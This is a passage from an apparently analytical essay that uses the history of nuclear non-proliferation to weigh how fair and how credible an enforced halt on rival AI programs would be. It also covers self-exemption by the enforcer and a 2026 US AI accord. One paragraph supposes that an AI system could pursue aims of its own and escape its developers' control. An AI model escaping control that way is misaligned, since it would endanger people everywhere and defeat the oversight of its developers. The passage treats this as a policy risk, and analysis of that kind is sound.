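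The five nuclear-weapon states were an obstacle as well as Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames them for resisting serious talk of disarmament. Although the five were quarreling about tests and arsenals, Flatoff and Kimball describe them as working together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean the five may keep their weapons indefinitely. Singh had complained in 1998 that the extension gave them this permission.

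The conference agreed on nothing about AI. An early draft mentioned keeping nuclear weapons under human control and reducing the risks from emerging technologies. The final version dropped both references and only encouraged discussion of the risks and benefits of such technologies. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concluded that the conference had failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. Even the early draft's stronger language concerned AI in nuclear forces and would not have restricted AI projects themselves.

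Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the last treaty limiting the strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. France announced a month later that it would enlarge its arsenal. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, warned after the conference that the five nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume other countries would keep their promises regardless.

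### Why states without weapons might accept the deal

In a well-known 1985 article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality," the American political scientist Joseph Nye defended the treaty by arguing that a state without nuclear weapons can be safer in an unequal world than in one where every state may have them. He later applied this idea to Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and was then invaded by Russia. Nye (2022) maintained that all countries would still gain more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation system than from arsenals of their own.

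Nye had helped run American non-proliferation policy as a State Department official. In *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime* (1981), he warned readers that this experience might be a barrier to his objectivity.

His argument does not depend on trusting the five, however. Suppose that 25 states could build nuclear weapons. An arsenal is worth *b* to its owner and costs every other state *c* in added danger. If all 25 build one, each ends up with *b* − 24*c*. If only five do, each of the five has *b* − 4*c* and each of the other 20 has −5*c*. The 20 are better off under the treaty than in a free-for-all if

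−5*c* > *b* − 24*c*, which means *b* < 19*c*.

With invented values of 10 for *b* and 1 for *c*, the results are as follows.

| Who has nuclear weapons | Result for each of the five | Result for each of the other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 states | −14 | −14 |
| Only the five | 6 | −5 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The 20 states without nuclear weapons gain 9 each by accepting the treaty instead of a free-for-all, and would gain another 5 if the five nuclear states disarmed. The five would lose 6 each by disarming, so they have a reason to defend the treaty and put off disarming under Article VI. Any one of the 20 could improve its result from −5 to 5 by arming while the others kept to the treaty, so each benefits from inspections of the rest.

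In the model, every arsenal threatens everyone equally. But a neighbor's bomb may matter far more than a distant one, and a country under American protection may want the United States to keep its weapons. Such a country may be better off with the treaty than with disarmament.

The argument also depends on how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty. Scheinman (2021) recalls predictions in the 1960s that 20 to 25 states could soon have them. Nine states have them now: the five that the treaty recognizes, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Scheinman mentions the treaty's rules as one reason the number is not higher, along with a widely shared norm, cooperation among the major powers and American security guarantees. The treaty's contribution is hard to separate from these. When eight states had nuclear weapons, the Carnegie Endowment (2000) reported that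 supporters of the treaty cited the three newcomers as proof that it had succeeded, while opponents cited them as proof that it had failed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation* takes the security argument further. It cites Ireland's first UN proposal, from 1958, which addressed the risks of accidental war and of "catalytic" war, in which one country's use of a nuclear weapon draws others in. Preventing such wars benefits all states, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. On this view, states without them had enough reason to give up the bomb, and to accept even discriminatory safeguards, without a promise of disarmament or civilian technology in exchange.

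Governments have mostly acted as if the treaty is worth having. Only India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, according to Hamidi, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Hamidi also disputes that the states without nuclear weapons merely submitted. In Geneva, Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers," and Poland's delegate denied that non-nuclear status was discriminatory.

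Membership is weaker evidence that a country is satisfied with the terms. A country may stay because leaving would alarm its neighbors, or because it still hopes that the five nuclear-weapon states will keep their side of the bargain.

### Tannenwald's condition

Tannenwald accepts that states may have unequal obligations if there is a principled basis for the difference. In the NPT, that basis is a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons tolerate the inequality because the five nuclear-weapon states promised to work toward ending it. She accepts that this may take a long time, but holds that the inequality must end eventually. Otherwise, the treaty becomes a means of managing the nuclear status quo in the interests of the five.

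She distinguishes between unfair results and unfair procedures. The results are unfair because some states have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, while others have to rely on law and restraint. The procedures are unfair because the UN Security Council enforces non-proliferation and no comparable body enforces disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty also hold permanent seats on the council, with vetoes.

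States without nuclear weapons complain that the deal has become worse since they signed it. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the United States has urged more countries to do without one. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment. South Korea resisted similar limits. Its leaders thought it unfair that Washington accepted such plants in Japan and Europe but not in their country, which was also an ally. There is a good safety argument for limiting enrichment, as Tannenwald acknowledges. But to states without these plants, it looks as if those that have them want to keep the technology to themselves.

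Nye and Tannenwald disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the treaty with different things. Nye compares it with a world of many nuclear-armed states, in which the have-nots would be worse off. Tannenwald compares it with what the five nuclear-weapon states promised. A have-not could accept both arguments, remain in the treaty and still refuse to do more for it.

### Do broken promises weaken compliance?

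The U.S. Congress hearing *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* was about whether American choices on disarmament affect foreign choices on non-proliferation. Representative Michael Turner said at the hearing that non-proliferation was about others having nuclear weapons and disarmament was "us giving up the weapons that we have."

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf has examined this "linkage" most fully. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), he compared the arguments for and against it and worked out what evidence could test them. He summarized the results in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*. A link could be direct, if the weapons of the five nuclear-weapon states lead another state to build its own, or indirect, if their failure to disarm makes other states less willing to help enforce the rules.

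Skeptics reply that regional enemies drive proliferation, so it makes no difference whether the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty disarm. Knopf finds this true of only some countries. Indian leaders, for example, often justified their bomb by pointing to that of China, which is both a regional enemy and one of the five.

Skeptics also point out that the United States and Russia have made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals since the Cold War without winning noticeably more support. Knopf answers that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about policies that suggest the five nuclear-weapon states intend to keep some forever. A government that retires old warheads while paying for a new generation of them may convince nobody that it intends to disarm. Knopf considers ratifying the ban on nuclear tests a stronger signal than further cuts.

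Others fear that American disarmament would instead frighten allies into building their own bombs. Studies introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) found that security guarantees reduce an ally's incentive to acquire nuclear weapons. But Knopf's research suggests that allies judge these guarantees by the quality of their relationship with the United States and pay little attention to the size of its arsenal.

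Knopf concludes that a visible commitment to disarmament would probably strengthen non-proliferation, but only modestly. He reaches this conclusion by weighing causal arguments and does not estimate the effect statistically.

Tannenwald provides more direct evidence for the indirect link. States that support the treaty have resisted tougher inspections, stricter rules on withdrawal and international control of nuclear fuel. They often object that these measures would add to their burdens, without disputing that the measures would work. In 2013 Brazil's delegate urged the parties to avoid anything that increased the imbalance between states with and without nuclear weapons. Economic interests could explain some of this resistance, and complaining about unfairness is a convenient way to hide them. But countries with very different interests raise the same objection.

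The evidence that unfairness causes states to break the treaty's central promise, not to acquire nuclear weapons, is much weaker. Very few parties have pursued these weapons, and each had other reasons for wanting them. The five nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm seems to have reduced other states' help with new rules and enforcement more than their compliance with the original ban.

### Applying the precedent to AI

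An AI enforcer would have reason to worry about the same loss of help, because it would need cooperation from countries that make chips, resell them or host data centers to keep chips from a rival. If Knopf is right, those countries would care less about how many chips the enforcer gave up than about whether it meant to keep its exemption permanently.

The largest difference between the NPT and an enforced halt is consent. The states without nuclear weapons signed the NPT and may leave it, whereas the target of an enforced halt has refused to agree to it. Consent affects the terms of an arrangement as well as its legitimacy. The American draft of 1965 had no disarmament clause, and the treaty gained one because the states without nuclear weapons pressed for it. An enforcer that can cut off a rival's chips does not need the rival's signature, so the rival has little leverage to obtain a promise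 that the enforcer will stop too.

The NPT also recognized the strongest rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, as nuclear-weapon states, and it did not stop either from racing the other. A state leading in AI, by contrast, would be imposing the halt on its closest competitor. Its private gain would therefore be larger, and its claim to be acting for safety would be harder to believe.

Negotiators in the 1960s could separate the two groups by a conspicuous event, a test explosion, and a fixed date. The line was less clear for states that had not tested. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the treaty does not define "manufacture," although Foster told the US Senate that building a prototype bomb would count. AI has no equivalent of the first test. Its capabilities grow gradually, and the leading American and Chinese models are only months apart. An enforcer could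 set the limit just above what its rival has built, or move it whenever the rival caught up.

A halt on AI would also take away more than the NPT does. The NPT's drafters could forbid bombs and still promise reactors, even though the technologies overlap. The same advanced AI model might help with both medicine and cyberattacks, so a state that stopped building such models would lose civilian benefits too. By Trivedi's distinction, this would be the kind of apartheid that India said it could not tolerate. The enforcer could offer access to its own models, much as the five promised under Article V to share the benefits of nuclear explosives, but the other states would then depend on it for the technology.

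Finally, a nuclear arsenal can kill by accident or through a reckless decision, but a warhead does not pursue aims of its own, as an AI system might. The enforcer could lose control of an AI system in its own laboratory, and being ahead may make that more likely. Suppose the leader's project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and four trailing projects have a 1% chance each, all independent. Stopping the four would reduce the total risk only from about 13.5% to 10%, while stopping the leader alone would reduce it to about 4%. Nye's defense of inequality would apply much better if the leader's project were the safest of the five.

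## What moved nuclear powers to enforce non-proliferation

Governments have used sanctions, sabotage and air strikes to stop nuclear programs, although no article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty authorizes its members to bomb a reactor. In 2003 they also invaded Iraq, whose suspected program turned out not to exist. Nuclear-armed states did much of this, and their position was like that of an AI leader halting its rivals, because they were protecting an advantage as well as, by their own account, preventing a catastrophe.

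A government may enforce non-proliferation because it fears harm to everyone, such as from an accident or terrorists who get hold of a bomb. It may fear an attack on itself, which is also a safety concern, but only for its own safety. Or it may want to stay free to threaten or invade a country that cannot hit back. A government can have all three motives at once.

### Freedom of action

The historian Francis Gavin thinks the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action, and that the safety of the world at large had little to do with it. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) argues that since 1945 the country has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread, and to limit the consequences when it failed. Gavin calls this "inhibition." Its tools include treaties, alliances, security guarantees,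 sanctions and preventive military action, which scholars rarely see as connected. He writes that Washington used them on friends as well as enemies.

*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, reproduces a passage in which Gavin denies that a desire for global security drives inhibition. He allows that global security may be a "welcome by-product" of inhibition.

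Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that the United States restrained other countries and improved its own nuclear arsenal for the same purpose. While it urged other countries to do without nuclear weapons, it kept seeking superiority in its own. Even after it accepted rough equality in numbers with the Soviet Union, it paid for accurate missiles and ways to track Soviet submarines, both of which would have helped in a first strike. These capabilities might also have limited the damage to American cities in a war, so they do not prove that Washington wanted only dominance.

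Some reviewers think Gavin's theory explains too much. Julia Macdonald notes that it counts even civilian nuclear cooperation and stationing American nuclear weapons in allied countries as inhibition, and wonders what would fall outside it. Elisabeth Roehrlich adds that officials had political reasons to exaggerate how consistent American policy had been. While promoting the NPT, the Johnson administration claimed in background papers that every administration since the Second World War had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The papers left out Atoms for Peace, an American program that had shared nuclear technology with other countries.

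In *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig predicts that the states most opposed to proliferation will be those whose freedom of action it limits most. He argues that a new nuclear arsenal does the most harm to states that can project conventional military power over its owner, because intervention becomes riskier for them and their threats become less believable. A state that could never have intervened loses much less, and may even gain, because the arsenal constrains stronger countries. An Iranian bomb, for example, would restrict the United States, which can send aircraft carriers to the Persian Gulf, more than it would restrict Brazil.

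Kroenig also tested the power-projection theory against a simpler one, that states oppose nuclear weapons held by enemies more than those held by friends. He found some support for both theories in the policies of the great powers between 1945 and 2000, but more for power projection.

Kroenig writes that other governments are reluctant to help Washington prevent proliferation because they understand its consequences "perfectly well," and that proliferation "disproportionately threatens the United States." If he is right, Washington was often asking them to help protect an interest they did not share.

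Loss of control over an AI system would be different, because a catastrophe that killed people everywhere would threaten Brazil as much as the United States. An AI system that gave its owner military power would fit Kroenig's theory much better. So if only militarily strong states supported a halt, others could reasonably suspect that it was meant to protect their military advantage. They could still be wrong, because weaker states might believe in the danger but leave the strong ones to deal with it.

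### Collusion between the superpowers

Scholars have usually described the NPT as either a bargain that most members had reason to accept or a cartel that the two superpowers imposed. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two in a game-theoretic model.

The players are the two superpowers and all the other states. Most of the others prefer few nuclear powers to many, so they give up the bomb voluntarily if they expect their neighbors to go without it too. A few want the bomb regardless. Someone has to coerce those few, or the rest will lose confidence and arm themselves.

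Coercion is burdensome, and each superpower could also gain by letting its own clients arm while the other held its clients back. Each superpower therefore restrains its clients in return for the other doing the same. Neither helps or shields a state seeking the bomb, and they share the burden of stopping it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the regime needs both voluntary compliance and collusion between the superpowers. Suppose that preventing a free-for-all is worth 10 units of effort to each of two superpowers, and that stopping one determined state takes 4. A superpower acting alone would stop at most two such states, using 8 units. If the superpowers shared the effort equally, they could stop five, using 10 units each. Ten determined states would require 20 units from each superpower, and the regime would collapse. It survives only if nearly all other states comply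 without coercion.

Coe and Vaynman think that the superpowers could have pushed for a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but that until well into the 1960s each saw more advantage in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. Then France and China built their own weapons and became difficult allies. Coe and Vaynman call the result collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense.

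The model predicts that the superpowers would pressure holdouts and offer them no support. Coe and Vaynman found support for these predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. They also infer that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with allies was the main cause. He thinks the Soviet Union mostly feared a West German bomb, and the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach American territory. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations as saying that the treaty "is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticize it. West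 Germany had accepted the treaty by then, and a nuclear-armed India could help balance China.

On either account the superpowers acted from self-interest, yet most other states got something they wanted. Each superpower also had a reason to watch for favoritism by the other. An AI leader that halted its closest rival would have no partner watching it in this way. The nearest equivalent to the regime Coe and Vaynman describe would be for the United States and China to stop third countries together, each checking that the other did not spare its friends. Such cooperation is fragile even for nuclear weapons, where the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that competition among the great powers is eroding it.

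### Which programs states attacked

Military force is the most drastic way to enforce non-proliferation. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They tested statistically which features of the two states made this more likely. An earlier version of the paper describes it as the first large-scale statistical analysis of the question.

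A study that counted only bombings, and not attacks that governments seriously considered, would leave out some of the most revealing decisions. President Kennedy, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs among the options. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

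Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three things made an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely:

- The two states had fought each other before.
- The state with the nuclear program was highly autocratic.
- The two states had divergent foreign policy interests.

Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated the effect of earlier violent conflict on attacks at 2.845 on their statistical model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues reran their data and code in 2020 and got the same figures. The rerun confirms the calculation, but it does not show that the data are complete or that earlier conflict caused the attacks.

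Across all cases, neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers, though such fears may have decided particular cases. Fuhrmann reports that India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and that the United States decided against attacking North Korea in 1994 partly because of the likely military consequences.

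Enforcement was selective. Every attack on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies including Australia, Britain, France and India also built or considered building the bomb. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked Britain's nuclear facilities in the early 1950s. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but left Algeria's facilities alone. Algeria was not friendly to Israel and may have wanted a bomb, but the two countries had not fought a major war.

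One would expect this pattern from a state that fears for its own safety. A country that has already fought its neighbor has more reason to fear the neighbor's bomb, and Fuhrmann argues that autocrats face fewer domestic limits on using nuclear weapons. But a state that wanted to keep its enemies weak would choose mostly the same targets. The third factor, divergent interests, is even harder to assign to one motive, since a state with opposed interests is both more likely to threaten an attacker and more useful to weaken.

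Not every case in the study involves a nuclear power enforcing a rule. Iran damaged Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr along with other economic targets. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Sobek, Foster and Robison looked at conflict more broadly and found that nuclear programs tend to bring violence on the states that start them. Their explanation is that other states are about to lose an advantage, so they have a reason to fight before the program is finished.

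### Programs that the enforcers tolerated

The United States tried to restrain even its friends' nuclear programs. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, which Maddux and Macdonald discuss, examined American policy toward Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. In each case the United States tried to prevent a bomb and failed, then got the country to agree not to test one or reveal it openly. Rabinowitz and Miller regard these deals as part of non-proliferation policy, since an open test might have encouraged other states to seek nuclear weapons.

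Still, these countries got a quiet understanding, whereas an enemy might have been bombed. Macdonald suspects that Washington would have pressed them harder if they had been less useful. For example, it could have made the sale of fighter jets to Israel conditional on Israel joining the NPT. *Defending Frenemies*, Taliaferro's study of American policy toward Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, concludes that containing Soviet influence was the ultimate goal of every administration from Kennedy's to the first President Bush's.

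Pakistan is the clearest case. American officials had been pressing it to stop its nuclear program when the Soviet Union invaded neighboring Afghanistan in December 1979. The program was no safer after the invasion, but Washington now wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, said that the United States still objected to the program but would "set that aside for the time being."

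### Iraq in 2003

Before they invaded Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments said it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November. On March 7 the head of the IAEA reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The team looking for chemical and biological weapons had found no stockpiles either and wanted several more months. The invasion began less than two weeks after the IAEA report.

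The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government set up to search the country after the invasion, published its main report in 2004. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991, and it found no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that he had wanted to rebuild these capabilities once sanctions ended.

The stated danger was therefore mostly absent, but that alone does not show that it was a pretext. Bas and Coe model a state that watches a rival's nuclear program through imperfect intelligence and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. In their model, uncertainty alone can cause "mistaken" preventive wars. Iraq had obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and even some governments that opposed the invasion suspected it of hiding weapons.

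The timing of the invasion is harder to explain as a mistake. Inspectors were in Iraq, and their findings were making the nuclear danger look smaller. Supporters of the invasion argued that Iraq was cooperating only because of the troops on its border, who could not stay there indefinitely. This was a weaker reason to refuse a few more months than to refuse to wait for years.

Washington also wanted a different government in Baghdad. A 1998 American law had made the removal of Saddam's regime official policy, and in his final ultimatum President George W. Bush demanded that Saddam and his sons leave the country. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, calls the invasion a regime-change war that the United States could start because no other great power was there to constrain it. Regime change can remove a danger if the ruler will rearm as soon as outsiders relax, but it also removes a hostile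 government. Once Washington had made it a condition, Iraq could no longer avoid the war by proving that it was disarmed.

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and the United States did not invade. Its nuclear program was far more advanced than anything in Iraq. But a war there would have exposed millions of South Koreans to North Korean artillery fire, so even a government that cared only about safety might have decided not to invade.

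### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in with strikes on nuclear sites. Both attackers had nuclear weapons, and Iran did not. The fighting lasted 12 days. Israel had already waged a covert campaign for years. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* lists alleged Israeli assassinations of nuclear scientists, drone attacks, and sabotage with the computer worm Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges used to enrich uranium. A second war broke out on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

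In 2025 Israel said that it was acting in self-defense, before Iran could build a bomb to use against it. The United States told the UN Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defense, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but extending this to a weapon that does not yet exist is much more controversial.

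The evidence about the danger was mixed. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade, and it was the only state without nuclear weapons producing such material. On June 12, the day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

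Critics of the attacks point to Israel's own arsenal. Experts generally believe Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, though it neither confirms nor denies this. It never signed the NPT, and its main nuclear facility, at Dimona, is not under IAEA safeguards. The United States has accommodated the arsenal since President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding in 1969, yet it has bombed a country in the same region that had no nuclear weapons.

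Defenders of the attacks answer that Iran broke a promise that Israel never made, and that Iranian leaders have repeatedly called for Israel to disappear. The first reply is legally sound, but it leaves a state that joined the treaty and accepted inspectors worse off than one that stayed out. The second is stronger, but it explains why Israel would fear an Iranian bomb, not why Iran or Egypt should feel safe beside an Israeli one. Fuhrmann reports that Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona in 1967. The double standard does not make Iran's program harmless, but it makes it hard to believe that the attackers were applying a general rule about nuclear danger.

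The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants but one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 but has not let inspectors see it. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported on November 13 that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites either, and four Western governments warn that nobody has verified the stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells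 UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

The attacks reduced what Iran could produce but left outsiders knowing much less about what it has. Bombing an AI data center could have the same effect if the target hid its remaining chips and expelled any inspectors. It would then be hard for the enforcer to tell when the danger had passed, and for other states to dispute a claim that the danger remained.

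### Separating danger from interest

The number of nuclear programs an enforcer stops on each side does not show whether it is biased without an estimate of how dangerous each program was. Suppose it stops eight of ten programs run by its enemies and one of ten run by its friends. If those nine were the only programs with more than a 5% chance of leading to a nuclear attack, an impartial judge who halted every program above 5% would have stopped the same nine. If eight of the friends' programs exceeded 5%, however, the enforcer spared seven of them for some reason other than risk.

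That estimate should date from before the decision and come from people with no stake in it, because an enforcer can easily describe its friends as responsible. It should also be clear about danger to whom, since a British bomb was never much of a threat to the United States but must have worried the Soviet Union more.

Cases in which the danger and the enforcer's interest pointed in different directions are more informative than totals.

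| Case | Danger | Enforcer's interest | What the enforcer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan after 1979 | The nuclear program continued | The United States needed help against the Soviet Union | Eased its pressure |
| India's test in 1974 | India showed that it could make a nuclear explosion | The Soviet Union valued India as a balance to China | Did not criticize the test |
| South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s | Both explored building a bomb | Both were American partners against communism | The United States pressed both to stop |
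| Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement | Enrichment was limited and under inspection | The United States and Iran remained hostile | The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions |

The cases of Pakistan and India support the view that other interests overrode concern about proliferation. Pakistan is the better evidence, because American policy changed when the strategic situation did, while Pakistan's nuclear program continued. Washington may have thought Soviet expansion was the greater danger, which could justify its policy, but American enforcement still depended on more than the danger from the bomb itself.

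Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both allies, to give up their nuclear weapons programs, which counts against the idea that it stopped only its enemies. This pressure does not show that it was acting for the world's safety, since Gavin would expect the same from a government trying to keep its freedom of action. An ally with its own bomb could draw the United States into a war or stop following its lead.

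The Iran nuclear agreement is the closest test of whether an enforcer would accept a remedy that left its rival in place. American critics argued that the agreement only postponed the danger, because its limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles. But after the United States withdrew, Iran sped up its nuclear work and exceeded the agreement's enrichment limits, as Horschig notes. Giving up limits that were working was a poor way to prevent an Iranian bomb. Withdrawal made more sense as a way to weaken Iran's economy and government, though the administration may also have sincerely expected sanctions to produce a stricter deal.

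Hostility between states would be a good guide to the risk of an attack using AI, but a poor guide to the risk of developers losing control of it. A hostile government with a powerful AI system might well use it to attack, so an enforcer worried about attack would have reason to choose targets much as the attacking states in Fuhrmann and Kreps's study did. Loss of control depends on how developers build, test and guard their systems, so a careless laboratory in a friendly democracy could be more dangerous in this respect than a careful one in a hostile autocracy. An enforcer that cited loss of control but chose its targets by hostility, with little attention to safety practices, would be making choices that did not match its stated reason.

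Much of the evidence about nuclear motives came from government archives that Gavin, Rabinowitz and Miller could read only decades after the decisions. Governments deciding whether to join the NPT in 1968 had no access to such records, and a government facing an AI halt would not have access to the enforcer's records either.

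## How a halt can spare the enforcer's own programs, and whether that can be justified

A government that cannot read the enforcer's records can still see which projects a halt stops and which it leaves running. The enforcer can exempt its own programs in at least five ways, some much easier to spot than others.

- The rule can name the states that may continue. The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, would work like this, since its members would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. Pax Silica, an American initiative, is a looser example. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that officials described it as a way to unite the countries that are home to the most advanced technology companies.
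- The rule can spare whatever existed on a certain date, as the NPT did with its 1967 cut-off. A ban on training new models after a given day would leave the leader with the best permitted models.
- The rule can set a limit above anything the leader has built.
- The rule can leave out military or secret work. The European Union's AI Act does this openly, since it does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.
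- The rule can treat both sides alike on paper and still leave the leader ahead.

Suppose a halt applies only to models that score above 120 on some measure of capability, and the enforcer's best model scores 100 while the rival's scores 85. Neither has to stop, and the rival has more room to grow. The limit becomes a self-exemption only if the enforcer raises it whenever its own models come close, or denies the rival chips in advance on the grounds that the rival is heading for 120.

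An enforcer may also publish no rule. If it cuts off a rival's chip supply and continues its own programs, it is exempt because nobody enforces a halt on it.

### Does the White House Accord cover the government?

The most prominent American commitment on frontier AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord does not halt anything, but a foreign government facing an American halt would want to know what restraint the United States had accepted at home and whether that restraint covered the U.S. government's own systems.

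Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team, then an outside auditor, should check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee the whole process. All four duties fall on companies rather than on a government agency. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, complains that the accord does not regulate autonomous weapons.

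The accord may still affect military systems indirectly, because the armed forces buy from the companies that signed it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on the military's classified networks. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on records of military work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If a company makes a model safer during training, the military's copy will probably be safer too. But none of the four layers requires the military to let an auditor see what it does with its copy, and the accord would not cover a model that an agency trained for itself.

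The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding," and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force that agreed to these dates with the companies answers to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose agencies have their own reasons to want powerful AI.

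Outsiders can learn little more from other American arrangements. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. The letter described it as a confidential process with priority access for the government. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise covers how both countries use military AI but does not limit what they build.

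### Equal rules with unequal effects

Suppose the leader has 90 units of compute and its rival has 10, which is close to the real ratio. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Four rules that mention neither country would have the following effects.

| Rule | Leader | Rival | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
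| Neither may add compute | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 | 80 |
| Both may grow by 50% | 135 | 15 | 9 to 1 | 120 |
| No training run may use more than 5 units | 90, enough for 18 runs at once | 10, enough for 2 runs at once | 9 to 1 | 80 |
| Neither may own more than 10 units | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

Freezing both sides' stocks of data centers preserves the lead exactly. Letting both grow by the same percentage keeps the ratio between them but widens the absolute gap. A leader with nine times as many data centers as its rival could agree to equal percentage growth and still build nine new ones for each one the rival built.

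The cap on training runs stops the leader from training a model too large for its rival to match. But the leader can run nine times as many experiments, and what it learns from them will improve its 5-unit models. Parallel research has diminishing returns, though. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relation held for whole countries, nine times the compute would mean research about three times as fast.

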